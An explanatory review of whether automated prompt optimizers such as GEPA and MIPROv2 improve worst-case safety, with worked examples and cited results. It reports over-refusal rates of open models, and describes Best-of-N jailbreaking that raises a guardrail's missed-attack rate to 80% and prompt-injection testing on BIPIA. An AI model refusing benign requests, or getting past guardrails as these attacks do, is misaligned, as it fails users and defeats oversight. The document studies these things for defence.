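# Does automated prompt optimization improve worst-case safety or only average-case performance?

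## Prompt optimizers and the different meanings of "worst case"

Automated prompt optimization methods aim to improve the written instructions given to a large language model. A prompt optimizer proposes new versions of an instruction, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the one that scores best. It changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were.

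Most prompt optimizers rank prompts by average score, but safety often depends on cases that barely affect an average, such as a rare dangerous request or an attacker who keeps rewording a question until it works. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that whether prompt optimization improves worst-case safety depends partly on what the optimizer scores. When it scores only the average, dangerous failures may fall, stay level or rise. Optimizers that score the worst case directly do better on it in some experiments. But part of a measured gain can be luck, the gain can vanish when a different model runs the same prompt, and good results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

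### System prompts and the effect of wording

A prompt is everything a language model receives before it produces any output. *Explaining prompt* (Rijo, 2026) says that a commercial product's prompt includes the user's question, the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the system has looked up, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example "Respond only in Spanish" on its documentation page *System prompts*.

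Deployed system prompts also contain safety rules that matter in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to its chat site's system prompt largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, published that September, attributes better handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations, to the site's safety instructions. The documentation page warns that system prompts do not guarantee complete protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safety rules.

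Models respond to an instruction's meaning and also to details that don't affect it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which changes to separators, capitalization and spacing shifted a model's scores, and paraphrased prompts changed how models ranked. The largest gap it mentions is 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model is old, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a current measurement.

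Why would two prompts with the same meaning produce different answers? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked inside the model. A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and transforms it layer by layer before predicting the next word. One might expect equivalent prompts to draw together along the way, much as pictures of the same object do inside an image classifier. They drift apart instead: in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between two such prompts grew from nearly zero to about 70 across the layers. Liu and Chu connect that distance to the output with an approximate bound,

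$$|\Delta \log \pi| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|,$$

where the left side is the change in the log probability of the next word, the first factor on the right measures how strongly the prediction reacts to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. A large distance permits a large difference in output without forcing one. When Liu and Chu set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell, which is decent evidence that the distance is part of the cause. Their models had four billion parameters or fewer, and whether the account fits the largest current models is open.

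This sensitivity allows a prompt optimizer to find better wordings. It is also worrying, because a rewording that helps on the scored examples may change behaviour on requests that nobody scored.

### What a prompt optimizer takes in and returns

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, treat the optimizer as a black box. With $p$ for a prompt, their description reads

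$$p^* = \mathcal{O}(p_0;\, M, M_{\text{opt}}, D_{\text{tr}}, D_{\text{val}}, r).$$

A prompt optimizer starts its search from a seed prompt $p_0$. The task model $M$ runs each prompt, and a second model $M_{\text{opt}}$ writes the candidates. The optimizer also needs labelled training examples $D_{\text{tr}}$, a validation set $D_{\text{val}}$ for comparing candidates, and a random seed $r$. It returns a single optimized prompt $p^*$ in ordinary language.

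The usual goal appears in Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{val}}}\big[f(M(p, x))\big].$$

Here $f$ scores the model's answer to request $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the mean over the validation set. No program can try every possible text, so optimizers such as GEPA, ProTeGi and MIPROv2 use different methods to search for approximate solutions. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard methods all maximize an average without constraints and return one winning prompt. If $f$ gives zero for any wrong answer, then getting the capital of Peru wrong receives the same score as helping a poisoner.

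### A running example and the two kinds of safety error

Suppose an assistant's validation set holds 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 hazardous. An optimizer has to choose between two prompts.

| | Ordinary requests handled correctly | Hazardous requests handled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 95% (9,405 of 9,900) | 40% (40 of 100) | 94.45% |
| Prompt B | 93% (9,207 of 9,900) | 95% (95 of 100) | 93.02% |

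Prompt A wins, although it fails 60 of the 100 hazardous requests. Its two-point lead on ordinary requests gives it 198 more correct responses than B, while B's 55-point lead on hazardous requests gives B only 55 more. A third prompt that made the model answer every request, and get all the ordinary ones right, would beat both with 99%.

A prompt that makes the model refuse everything handles all 100 hazardous requests correctly but gets every other request wrong. An evaluation therefore has to count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, which *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) calls harmful compliance and over-refusal. Across the 21 open-weight models in its audit, the two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.032$). Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both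 rates below 1%.

So some models are simply better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. Can a prompt make a given model better at it? Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, put this to 13 models, holding the requests fixed and varying the system prompt. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, with $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

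$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. Replacing vague safety instructions with explicit ones that included a fallback rule lowered $c$ from 0.506 to 0.363. Mean $d'$ did not change significantly (2.36 to 2.41).

In the running example, if all of prompt A's mistakes on ordinary requests are needless refusals, $H$ is 40%, $F$ is 5% and $d'$ is about 1.39. Under this statistical model, a rewrite that only made the language model readier to refuse, enough to catch 95% of hazardous requests, would also make it wrongly refuse 60% of ordinary ones. Prompt B catches the same 95% while refusing only 7% of ordinary requests, with a $d'$ of about 3.12. B is far better at telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones, and the results from Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest that such prompts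 are hard to write. This evidence is limited, because they tested the three frontier models among their 13 on only 28 to 30 requests each and did not use an optimizer to search for prompts.

Search can sometimes improve one error rate without worsening the other. Jawad and colleagues ran optimizers on a guardrail, a filter that decides whether an AI system allows or blocks an input. They tested it on BIPIA, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and reported the missed-attack rate (the share of malicious inputs it allows) and the benign pass rate (the share of harmless inputs it allows).

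| Model running the guardrail | Prompt | Missed attacks | Benign inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | seed | 60% | 90% |
| gpt-4o-mini | GEPA | 33% | 90% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | seed | 38% | 93% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | GEPA | 40% | 95% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | ProTeGi | 15% | 78% |

On the older model, GEPA nearly halved the missed attacks without blocking more harmless traffic. On the newer model, GEPA changed safety by only two points, which is too little to conclude much from, and ProTeGi improved safety but also blocked more harmless inputs. None of these searches set a limit on missed attacks, so mixed results are about what one should expect.

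### Four worst cases

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) finds "robust" used in this literature for work on unfamiliar groups of data, shifted distributions and jailbreaks, which are different goals. In the table below, $\ell(p,x)$ is the loss when the model handles request $x$ under prompt $p$. With 0-1 loss, $\ell(p,x)$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each formula is a quantity for the optimizer to minimize.

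| Goal | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|
| Average case | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(p,x)]$ |
| Worst predefined group | $\max_{g\in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_g}[\ell(p,x)]$ |
| Worst shift in the mix of inputs | $\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(p,x)]$ |
| Tail of rare or severe failures | $\frac{1}{\beta n}\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} \ell_{(i)}(p)$ |
| Adaptive attacker | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h}\big[\max_{x'\in A_p(x)} \ell(p,x')\big]$ |

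The group objective needs a list of groups $G$ chosen in advance, where $D_g$ denotes the requests in group $g$. In the running example, the groups are ordinary and hazardous requests. A's worst group failure rate is 60% and B's is 7%, so B does much better on this objective. But the objective doesn't protect subgroups that have no label of their own. If B's five hazardous failures were the only five requests about self-harm, B would fail that topic completely and still have a worst-group accuracy of 93%. Real models show similar unevenness. On the ToxiGen benchmark, Al Hasan and Biswas measured an over-refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B of 8.61% overall and 16.32% on benign prompts that mention Jewish people. The two kinds of error also matter within groups. Marchenko and Somov average the accuracy on toxic and harmless comments inside each group before finding the worst group, because the minimum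 over separate classes can rise while accuracy on the other class falls sharply.

The next row is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* as choosing the decision that does best under the least favourable distribution in a stated set, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$. Which prompt counts as robust depends on that set. If the hazardous share of requests can be anywhere from 0% to 3%, A fails at most 6.65% of requests and B at most 7%, so A is the robust choice even though it mishandles most hazardous requests. If the share can reach 10%, A's worst rate rises to 10.5%, while B's stays at 7%. A prompt can therefore pass a test of robustness to distribution shift and still fail badly on a group if the test includes only small shifts.

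Tail objectives look at the worst outcomes, whichever group they come from. In the formula, $n$ is the number of requests and $\ell_{(1)}, \ell_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the losses from largest to smallest, so the sum gives the mean loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of cases. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It reflects severity when the losses differ in size. Suppose a mishandled hazardous request counts as a loss of 3 and any other mistake as a loss of 1. A still has the lower average loss, at 0.0675 against 0.0708 for B. But over the worst 1% of cases the mean loss is 2.2 for A and 1.1 for B, so the tail objective selects B. A tail objective can still miss a group whose losses are all minor. If the assistant needlessly refused every harmless question in Amharic, each refusal would be a minor loss, and none would enter the worst 1% as long as more serious failures elsewhere filled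 it.

An adaptive attacker adjusts inputs after seeing how the system responds. In the last row, $D_h$ is the distribution of harmful requests, and $A_p(x)$ is the set of variants of request $x$ that the attacker can reach against prompt $p$ within some budget of attempts. Without this limit, an attacker would probably find a failure under any useful prompt, and all such prompts would then score the same.

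Good results in the first three senses offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Prompt B stops 95% of hazardous requests as they arrive, but if every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but measured miss rates also rise with repeated attempts. Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrail prompts with Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker submits up to N variants of an attack and needs only one to pass. With gpt-4o-mini as the filter, GEPA's prompt missed 33% of attacks on the ordinary test set and 80% once the attacker had 100 tries. MIPROv2's prompt went from 37% to 80% within 40 tries. Best-of-N varies the attack at random, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer attempts.

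## How prompt optimizers score and choose a prompt

Nearly all prompt optimizers propose, run, score and select prompts in repeated rounds, each starting from the best candidates of the previous round. Ramnath and colleagues describe this as a general algorithm that stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the scores settle, and returns the surviving prompt with the highest average score.

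Prompt optimizers differ much more in how they propose candidate prompts than in how they select one. The selection step determines how much a rare failure counts.

### From APE to MIPROv2

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a language model some inputs with their correct outputs, has it generate many guesses at the instruction that would produce those outputs, and scores the guesses. The highest-scoring instructions did about as well as or better than human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

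In OPRO, the model that proposes prompts is given earlier instructions with their scores and writes a new one intended to score higher. In ProTeGi, a model reads the task model's mistakes, explains what is wrong with the prompt and rewrites it accordingly. According to Ramnath and colleagues, ProTeGi samples several of these criticisms per round, turns each into several new prompts and adds paraphrases as further candidates. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts, as an evolutionary algorithm would. A language model alters one prompt (mutation) or combines parts of two (crossover), and high-scoring prompts are kept for the next round.

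*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, an optimizer for programs that chain several model calls, each with its own prompt. MIPRO searches over instructions and worked examples together. It collects the examples by running training inputs through the program and keeping the runs that score above a threshold. A proposing model writes candidate instructions from a summary of the data and the program. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will do well, and MIPRO tests the promising ones on small random batches. At intervals, it takes the combination with the best mean score so far and scores it on the full training set. It returns the combination with the highest full-set score.

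Rare cases can also be missing from the worked examples. In the running example, 1% of requests are hazardous, so a prompt with four examples drawn from random traffic has roughly a 4% chance of including at least one hazardous request. The chance is even lower if the current prompt usually fails on such requests, because failed runs are never used as examples.

APE, OPRO, ProTeGi and EvoPrompt are now mostly of historical interest, although researchers still run OPRO and ProTeGi in experiments. Work from 2026 repeatedly uses MIPROv2, the successor to MIPRO, and especially GEPA. Both come with DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) uses DSPy's version of GEPA to find mistakes in clinical text, and *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) applies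 GEPA to an agent that does research and cites its sources.

### GEPA step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, named their optimizer after its two ingredients, genetic search and a Pareto frontier. It starts with a pool that holds only the seed prompt and splits its data into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, on which it compares prompts. Then it repeats five steps:

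1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the parent on a minibatch, a small random sample from the feedback set (three examples in the published experiments). Record the full execution trace: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs. The scoring function returns a number for each example and, where possible, a written explanation such as a compiler error or a list of missed requirements.
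3. Give the prompt, traces and feedback to a second model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revision. If the system has several prompts, revise one at a time, in rotation.
4. Run the revision on the same minibatch. Discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
5. Run an accepted revision on the whole validation set, store its score on every item, and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

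The third step, reflection, is the main difference from a plain search over scores. It uses traces, which often show exactly where the model went wrong, whereas a score of zero shows only that the answer failed. The reflecting model's standing instructions are to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task", so GEPA's prompts tend to become detailed rulebooks. A rule that fixes one failure may break something that used to work. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore pairs failures with similar examples that the prompt already handles, so the editing model can see what to preserve. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, one such fix raised accuracy on unseen questions from 51.4% to 60.4%.

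GEPA uses the frontier in the first step, when it chooses a parent prompt. Always choosing the prompt with the best average score tends to get the search stuck, because it uses the whole budget to refine one idea. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation item, then drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every item. It picks the next parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of items on which a prompt has the top score.

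Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models. They compared it with MIPROv2 and, on the open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
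| IFBench (precise output rules) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer (evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
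| Mean | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models, by about seven points on average. It also beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, all except AIME. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs of the system per task, while GRPO used 24,000. These are large gains in average performance, though both models are small by the standards of late 2026.

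GEPA's use of the frontier seems to improve its results. On four of the tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.44 points over the seed prompt, compared with 6.05 for a version that always revised the prompt with the best average score and 5.11 for one that kept the top four prompts, as ProTeGi does.

IFBench is the most interesting benchmark for safety because its test set contains types of output rule that never occur in the training or validation data. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained only 1.71 points. The version that always revises the best prompt dropped from 36.90 to 30.44, and a variant of GEPA that also merges prompts fell to 28.23. Both lower-scoring prompts must have scored at least as well as the seed on validation, because the seed is always in the pool, but they did much worse than the seed on new types of rule.

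The loop can also optimize for a lower score. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA found an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction kept the task description and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most responses then ended with the placeholder text from the formatting rule instead of an answer.

### When the seed prompt is defective

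GEPA can make a prompt worse even on the task it is optimizing. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia et al., 2026) tested GEPA on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, starting from the official GEPA seed prompt for that task. The seed prompt specified two output fields, the final answer followed by the step-by-step solution. A language model writes from left to right, so Qwen3-4B had to give its answer before working through the problem.

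| Seed prompt | No optimization | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Official, answer field first | 23.81% | 13.50% |
| Same prompt, fields swapped by hand | 85.59% | 86.53% |
| One short instruction, answer field only | 20.67% | 21.68% |

Swapping two lines of the prompt by hand raised the score by about 62 points, but GEPA never tried this. Its reflecting model, Qwen3-8B, responded to wrong answers with advice to check the arithmetic, read "more than half" carefully, and show every step. With GPT-4o-mini as the reflecting model, GEPA avoided the loss and finished at 23.43%, but it still didn't find the problem with the line order.

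The validation scores didn't predict the poor test result either. GEPA's best prompt scored 38% on the 50 validation problems, compared with 26% for the seed prompt, but only 13.50% on the test. The drop from 38% is about five standard errors for 50 random problems, so chance in which problems were sampled probably doesn't fully explain it.

Liu and colleagues used only one random seed and a small model with its thinking mode switched off. A model that reasons before it starts on the output fields would probably be affected much less. Their own optimizer, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same defective prompt, but it works from a list of common faults whose first entry is the order of answer and reasoning. Without the list, it reached 22.97%.

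Other results are mixed. *ESPO* (2026) starts several optimizers from deliberately weak seed prompts that average 31.12% over seven datasets, and GEPA raises that average to 70.91%. *MAGE* (2026) starts from a good seed and reports that GEPA made it worse. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original seed. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

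GEPA may repair a seed prompt when the failures reveal its fault. One of *ESPO*'s weak seeds told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets, and a few misclassified tweets make that fault fairly obvious. Wrong sums don't make it as obvious that two output fields are in the wrong order. A safety prompt could easily have this second kind of fault, for example if it asked for the full answer before an assessment of the risk.

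### A prompt that handles the rare case

GEPA chooses parents by one rule and the final prompt by another, and the difference matters for rare failures. Take a validation set of ten items, nine ordinary requests and one attack, and two prompts in the pool:

| | Ordinary items 1–7 | Ordinary items 8–9 | Attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | pass | pass | fail | 0.9 |
| Prompt B | pass | fail | pass | 0.8 |

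Both prompts are on the frontier. A has the top score on nine items and B on eight, so GEPA picks A as the next parent with probability 9/17 (about 53%) and B with probability 8/17 (about 47%). An optimizer that always revised the prompt with the best average score would never choose B for revision. But if the budget runs out at this point, GEPA returns A because its average score is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, so the user never sees B, the only prompt that stopped the attack.

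This argument against GEPA is incomplete, because GEPA keeps B in order to build on it. Suppose GEPA picks B to revise, the minibatch contains a request like items 8 and 9, and the reflecting model adds a rule that fixes both items. If the new prompt still stops the attack, it passes all ten items, so it also beats A on average and GEPA returns it. Keeping B on the frontier would then have improved both the worst case and the average, in a way that an optimizer that had discarded B would probably have missed.

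Merging can do something similar, but only in systems with more than one prompt. GEPA's merge step takes two descendants of a common ancestor and copies whole prompts from each, so one descendant might supply the search prompt and the other the answering prompt. It does not blend two versions of the same prompt, so an assistant with a single system prompt has to rely on mutation. On the two math tasks, where the system has one prompt, Agrawal and colleagues report identical scores with and without merging.

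Mutation has its own weak point, the acceptance test on three examples. In the running example, a random minibatch of three has no hazardous request about 97% of the time ($0.99^3 \approx 0.970$). On such a minibatch, a revision that helps only with hazardous requests can't beat its parent's average except by luck, and GEPA discards it before scoring it on the validation set. A revision of B that fixes an ordinary request but lets the attack through again would pass the same test. The full validation run would then record that failure, but as one item among ten.

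B's place on the frontier also depends on a single validation item, the attack. Without it, A matches or beats B on every item, and GEPA drops B.

### What a small validation set misses

If a fraction $q$ of requests is of some rare kind, the chance that $n$ random validation items include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

The table gives this chance for the hazardous requests in the running example and for a rarer topic with five requests in 10,000, such as the self-harm requests in the earlier variation on prompt B.

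| Examples | Where this size occurs | No hazardous request (1%) | No request on the rarer topic (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GEPA's minibatch | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20 | low end of usual GEPA practice | 82% | 99% |
| 24 | the deep-research agent | 79% | 99% |
| 50 | the GSM8K experiment with the defective seed | 61% | 98% |
| 300 | the largest sets in the GEPA experiments | 5% | 86% |

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* gives 20 to 100 examples as the range reported for GEPA. A random sample of 20 requests will usually contain no hazardous ones, so every candidate prompt will look equally safe. To have a 95% chance of including at least one hazardous request, the sample needs 299 requests if 1% of traffic is hazardous, and nearly 6,000 if 0.05% is.

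Including one hazardous request is also not enough to measure a failure rate. A sample of 300 items would contain three on average. Prompt A, which handles 40% of hazardous requests correctly, would get all three right about 6% of the time, and prompt B, which handles 95% correctly, would get at least one wrong about 14% of the time.

Small sets also inflate the score of whichever prompt wins. An optimizer that picks the best of many noisy scores picks partly for luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model it for a single round with $K$ candidates. Suppose the candidates' true effects have standard deviation $s$, and the part of the measurement error that differs between candidates has standard deviation $e$. On fresh examples, the winner's measured gain then exceeds its true gain by an average of

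$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. With four candidates, $s$ at 3 points and $e$ at 8 points, the overstatement is 7.7 points. Sixteen times as many examples cut $e$ to 2 points and the overstatement to 1.1.

Real optimizers reuse the same validation set round after round, which this formula doesn't cover, so Hu and Tang also measured the effect directly. They ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and tested its prompts on 600 held-out items. With 16 validation items, the gain on TREC, a question-classification task, was 38.8 points on the validation set but 19.2 on the held-out items. On Banking77, a task that involves sorting customer queries, the gain was 18.8 points on the validation set but 1.2 on the held-out items. On GSM8K, the validation score rose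 by 6.2 points, but the prompt scored 0.9 points below the seed on the held-out items. With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

A larger validation set does not always improve average accuracy much. Hu and Tang found that GEPA's real gain on TREC hardly depended on the size of the set. With the same total budget, it gained 18.5 points with 16 items, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. Comparing prompts on a smaller set uses less of that budget, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with 16 items as with 256, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2, which had much the same candidate instructions in both conditions, did benefit from more items, gaining 11.4 points on TREC with 256 and 5.8 with 16.

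Saving compute is another reason to validate less. Most of GEPA's budget goes to validation, and Agrawal and colleagues propose reducing this with smaller or changing validation sets. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that make 20 full validation runs where GEPA makes 30, and one of these variants scores best in seven of ten comparisons. These savings are reasonable for someone who cares only about average performance. But a set of 16 random items has an 85% chance of containing no hazardous request, and testing ten times as many prompts on the same 16 items doesn't lower that chance.

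### Choosing better examples

If the evaluation set has to be small, perhaps the optimizer should not draw its examples at random. IPOMP, the method in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025), groups examples by meaning, adds cases near the boundaries between groups, and then adjusts the selection based on the model's performance on the examples during the search.

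Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, turn the choice into an explicit objective. One version looks for a subset $S$ that covers the whole pool $D$:

$$F(S) = \sum_{j \in D} \max_{i \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j).$$

Each example in the pool contributes to the objective $F$ its similarity to the nearest selected example. The method builds the selected set $S$ greedily, adding whichever example raises $F$ most. Because $F$ is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, the greedy choice reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible value. Other versions favour examples on which the model has low confidence, or weight the coverage towards them.

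They tested these choices with OPRO on two math benchmarks and a set of hard science questions. The unoptimized prompt averaged 62.0%. OPRO averaged 66.0% with random examples, 66.1% with IPOMP's selection, and 67.6% with the best new method, which asks the model how confident it is. Selecting examples purely for coverage gave 64.6%, which is worse than random selection. These differences are small, come from one optimizer and one pair of models, and measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether careful selection catches rare failures.

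The objectives themselves give some reason for doubt. Coverage counts every example in the pool equally, so a small group has little influence on which examples are selected. Suppose one hazardous example would raise the similarity of all 100 hazardous requests from 0.6 to 0.9, adding 30 to $F$, while another recipe question would raise 1,000 recipe requests from 0.80 to 0.85, adding 50. The greedy method selects the recipe question first. It does select hazardous examples once the larger groups are well covered, which is better than leaving them to chance, but a budget of 20 may run out before then. Selecting for low confidence can also miss dangerous requests, because if the model confidently complies with one, the method treats it as an easy example and skips it.

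The direct remedy is to add hazardous requests to the validation set. If they make up a share $q$ of the set, prompt A from the running example averages $0.95 - 0.55q$ and prompt B averages $0.93 + 0.02q$. B overtakes A once $q$ passes about 3.5%, or 11 items in 300. Above that share, the unchanged optimizer returns the safer prompt. When half the items are hazardous, B leads by 94% to 67.5%. However, the reported average no longer reflects performance on real traffic, and the added items help only with the hazards that someone thought to include.

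## What happens to safety when it is unscored or one part of the score

Most prompt optimizers score only how well the model does its task. They can still change how it handles dangerous requests, because the same prompt affects both. Whether safety improves or gets worse depends on how it varies with task performance across the candidate prompts.

### Optimizers that score only the task

Suppose an optimizer keeps the best of $K$ candidates by task score, and the candidates' task and safety scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If the safety scores have standard deviation $\sigma_S$, the winner's safety differs from the average candidate's by an expected

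$$\rho\,\sigma_S\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the same factor as in the formula for the winner's curse. With sixteen candidates, a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of $-0.3$, the winner is 5.3 points less safe than the average candidate. A correlation of $+0.3$ makes it 5.3 points safer. With no correlation the expected change is zero, but a single winner can easily land 10 points above or below the average, and its task score gives no warning.

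In an early comparison of this kind, *Survival of the Safest*, Sinha, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested prompts from four optimizers that score only the task: APE, the evolutionary methods PromptBreeder and PhaseEvo, and InstructZero, which uses a statistical search. They measured safety on 150 items from the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark, spread evenly over six kinds of harm. MD-Judge, a model fine-tuned to recognize unsafe responses, scored the results. Higher scores are better in both columns for each task.

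| Optimizer | Sentiment: task | Sentiment: safety | Orthography: task | Orthography: safety | Animal taxonomy: task | Animal taxonomy: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 0.930 | 0.960 | 0.690 | 0.300 | 0.790 | 1.000 |
| InstructZero | 0.930 | 0.980 | 0.510 | 0.360 | 0.820 | 0.910 |
| PhaseEvo | 0.940 | 0.630 | 0.720 | 0.407 | 0.960 | 0.480 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.630 | 1.000 | 0.960 |

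All four orthography prompts had poor safety scores, but on the other tasks some prompts reached a safety score of 1.000 without being optimized for safety. PhaseEvo's prompts had the highest task scores for sentiment and orthography, but its sentiment prompt was much less safe than the other three. PromptBreeder's taxonomy prompt scored very well on both the task and safety, so a high task score doesn't require poor safety.

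These results don't show that optimization lowered safety, because the comparison leaves out the seed prompts. An unoptimized orthography prompt might also have scored 0.300. The perfect scores may also be weak evidence that the model can recognize a dangerous request. A prompt that limits the model to answering "positive" or "negative" may get one of those words in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions, which is harmless whether or not the model recognized the danger.

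Experiments on privacy do include measurements from before optimization. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a small trusted model on the user's hardware rewrites a request to remove private details, sends the rewrite to a stronger outside model, and uses the reply to answer the user. Leakage is the share of a request's private details that reaches the outside model, averaged over requests. An optimizer can revise both of the system's prompts, one for the rewrite and one for the final answer.

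Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, optimized this system without scoring leakage. Their score combined answer quality, whether the rewrite was a proper prompt, and k-anonymity, an estimate of how many people fit the description in the rewrite. They measured leakage on 237 requests that the optimizer had not used. Leakage rose for four of the six local models and fell for two. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 35.1% to 66.5%, and answer quality got slightly worse. With Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 29.1% to 11.0%, and quality rose by 13 points.

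When leakage was not scored, it rose sharply in some cases and fell sharply in others. The k-anonymity term was meant to protect privacy, but it hardly changed for most models, so it probably had little influence on which prompt the optimizer chose. The optimizer also had only 166 requests, which makes the results for individual models less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Weighted safety scores

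The obvious remedy is to put safety in the score. Sinha and colleagues choose the prompt

$$p^* = \arg\max_p\;\big[(1-w)\,T(p) + w\,S(p)\big],$$

where $T$ is the task score, $S$ the safety score and $w$ the weight on safety. Their method first generates variations of a seed prompt. It then works on one objective at a time: a model reads the failures on that objective and suggests a remedy, and a second call rewrites the prompt accordingly. When the best weighted score stops improving by more than 0.01, the method switches to the other objective. Finally, it combines pairs of prompts and ranks the results by weighted score. A run used 50 task examples, 60 safety examples and about 12,000 model calls.

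Working on each objective until progress stalls seems to improve safety on some tasks. On animal taxonomy, the prompts in the pool averaged 0.785 on safety under this schedule, compared with 0.046 when the method switched objectives after every step. On sentiment, the two schedules gave the same result.

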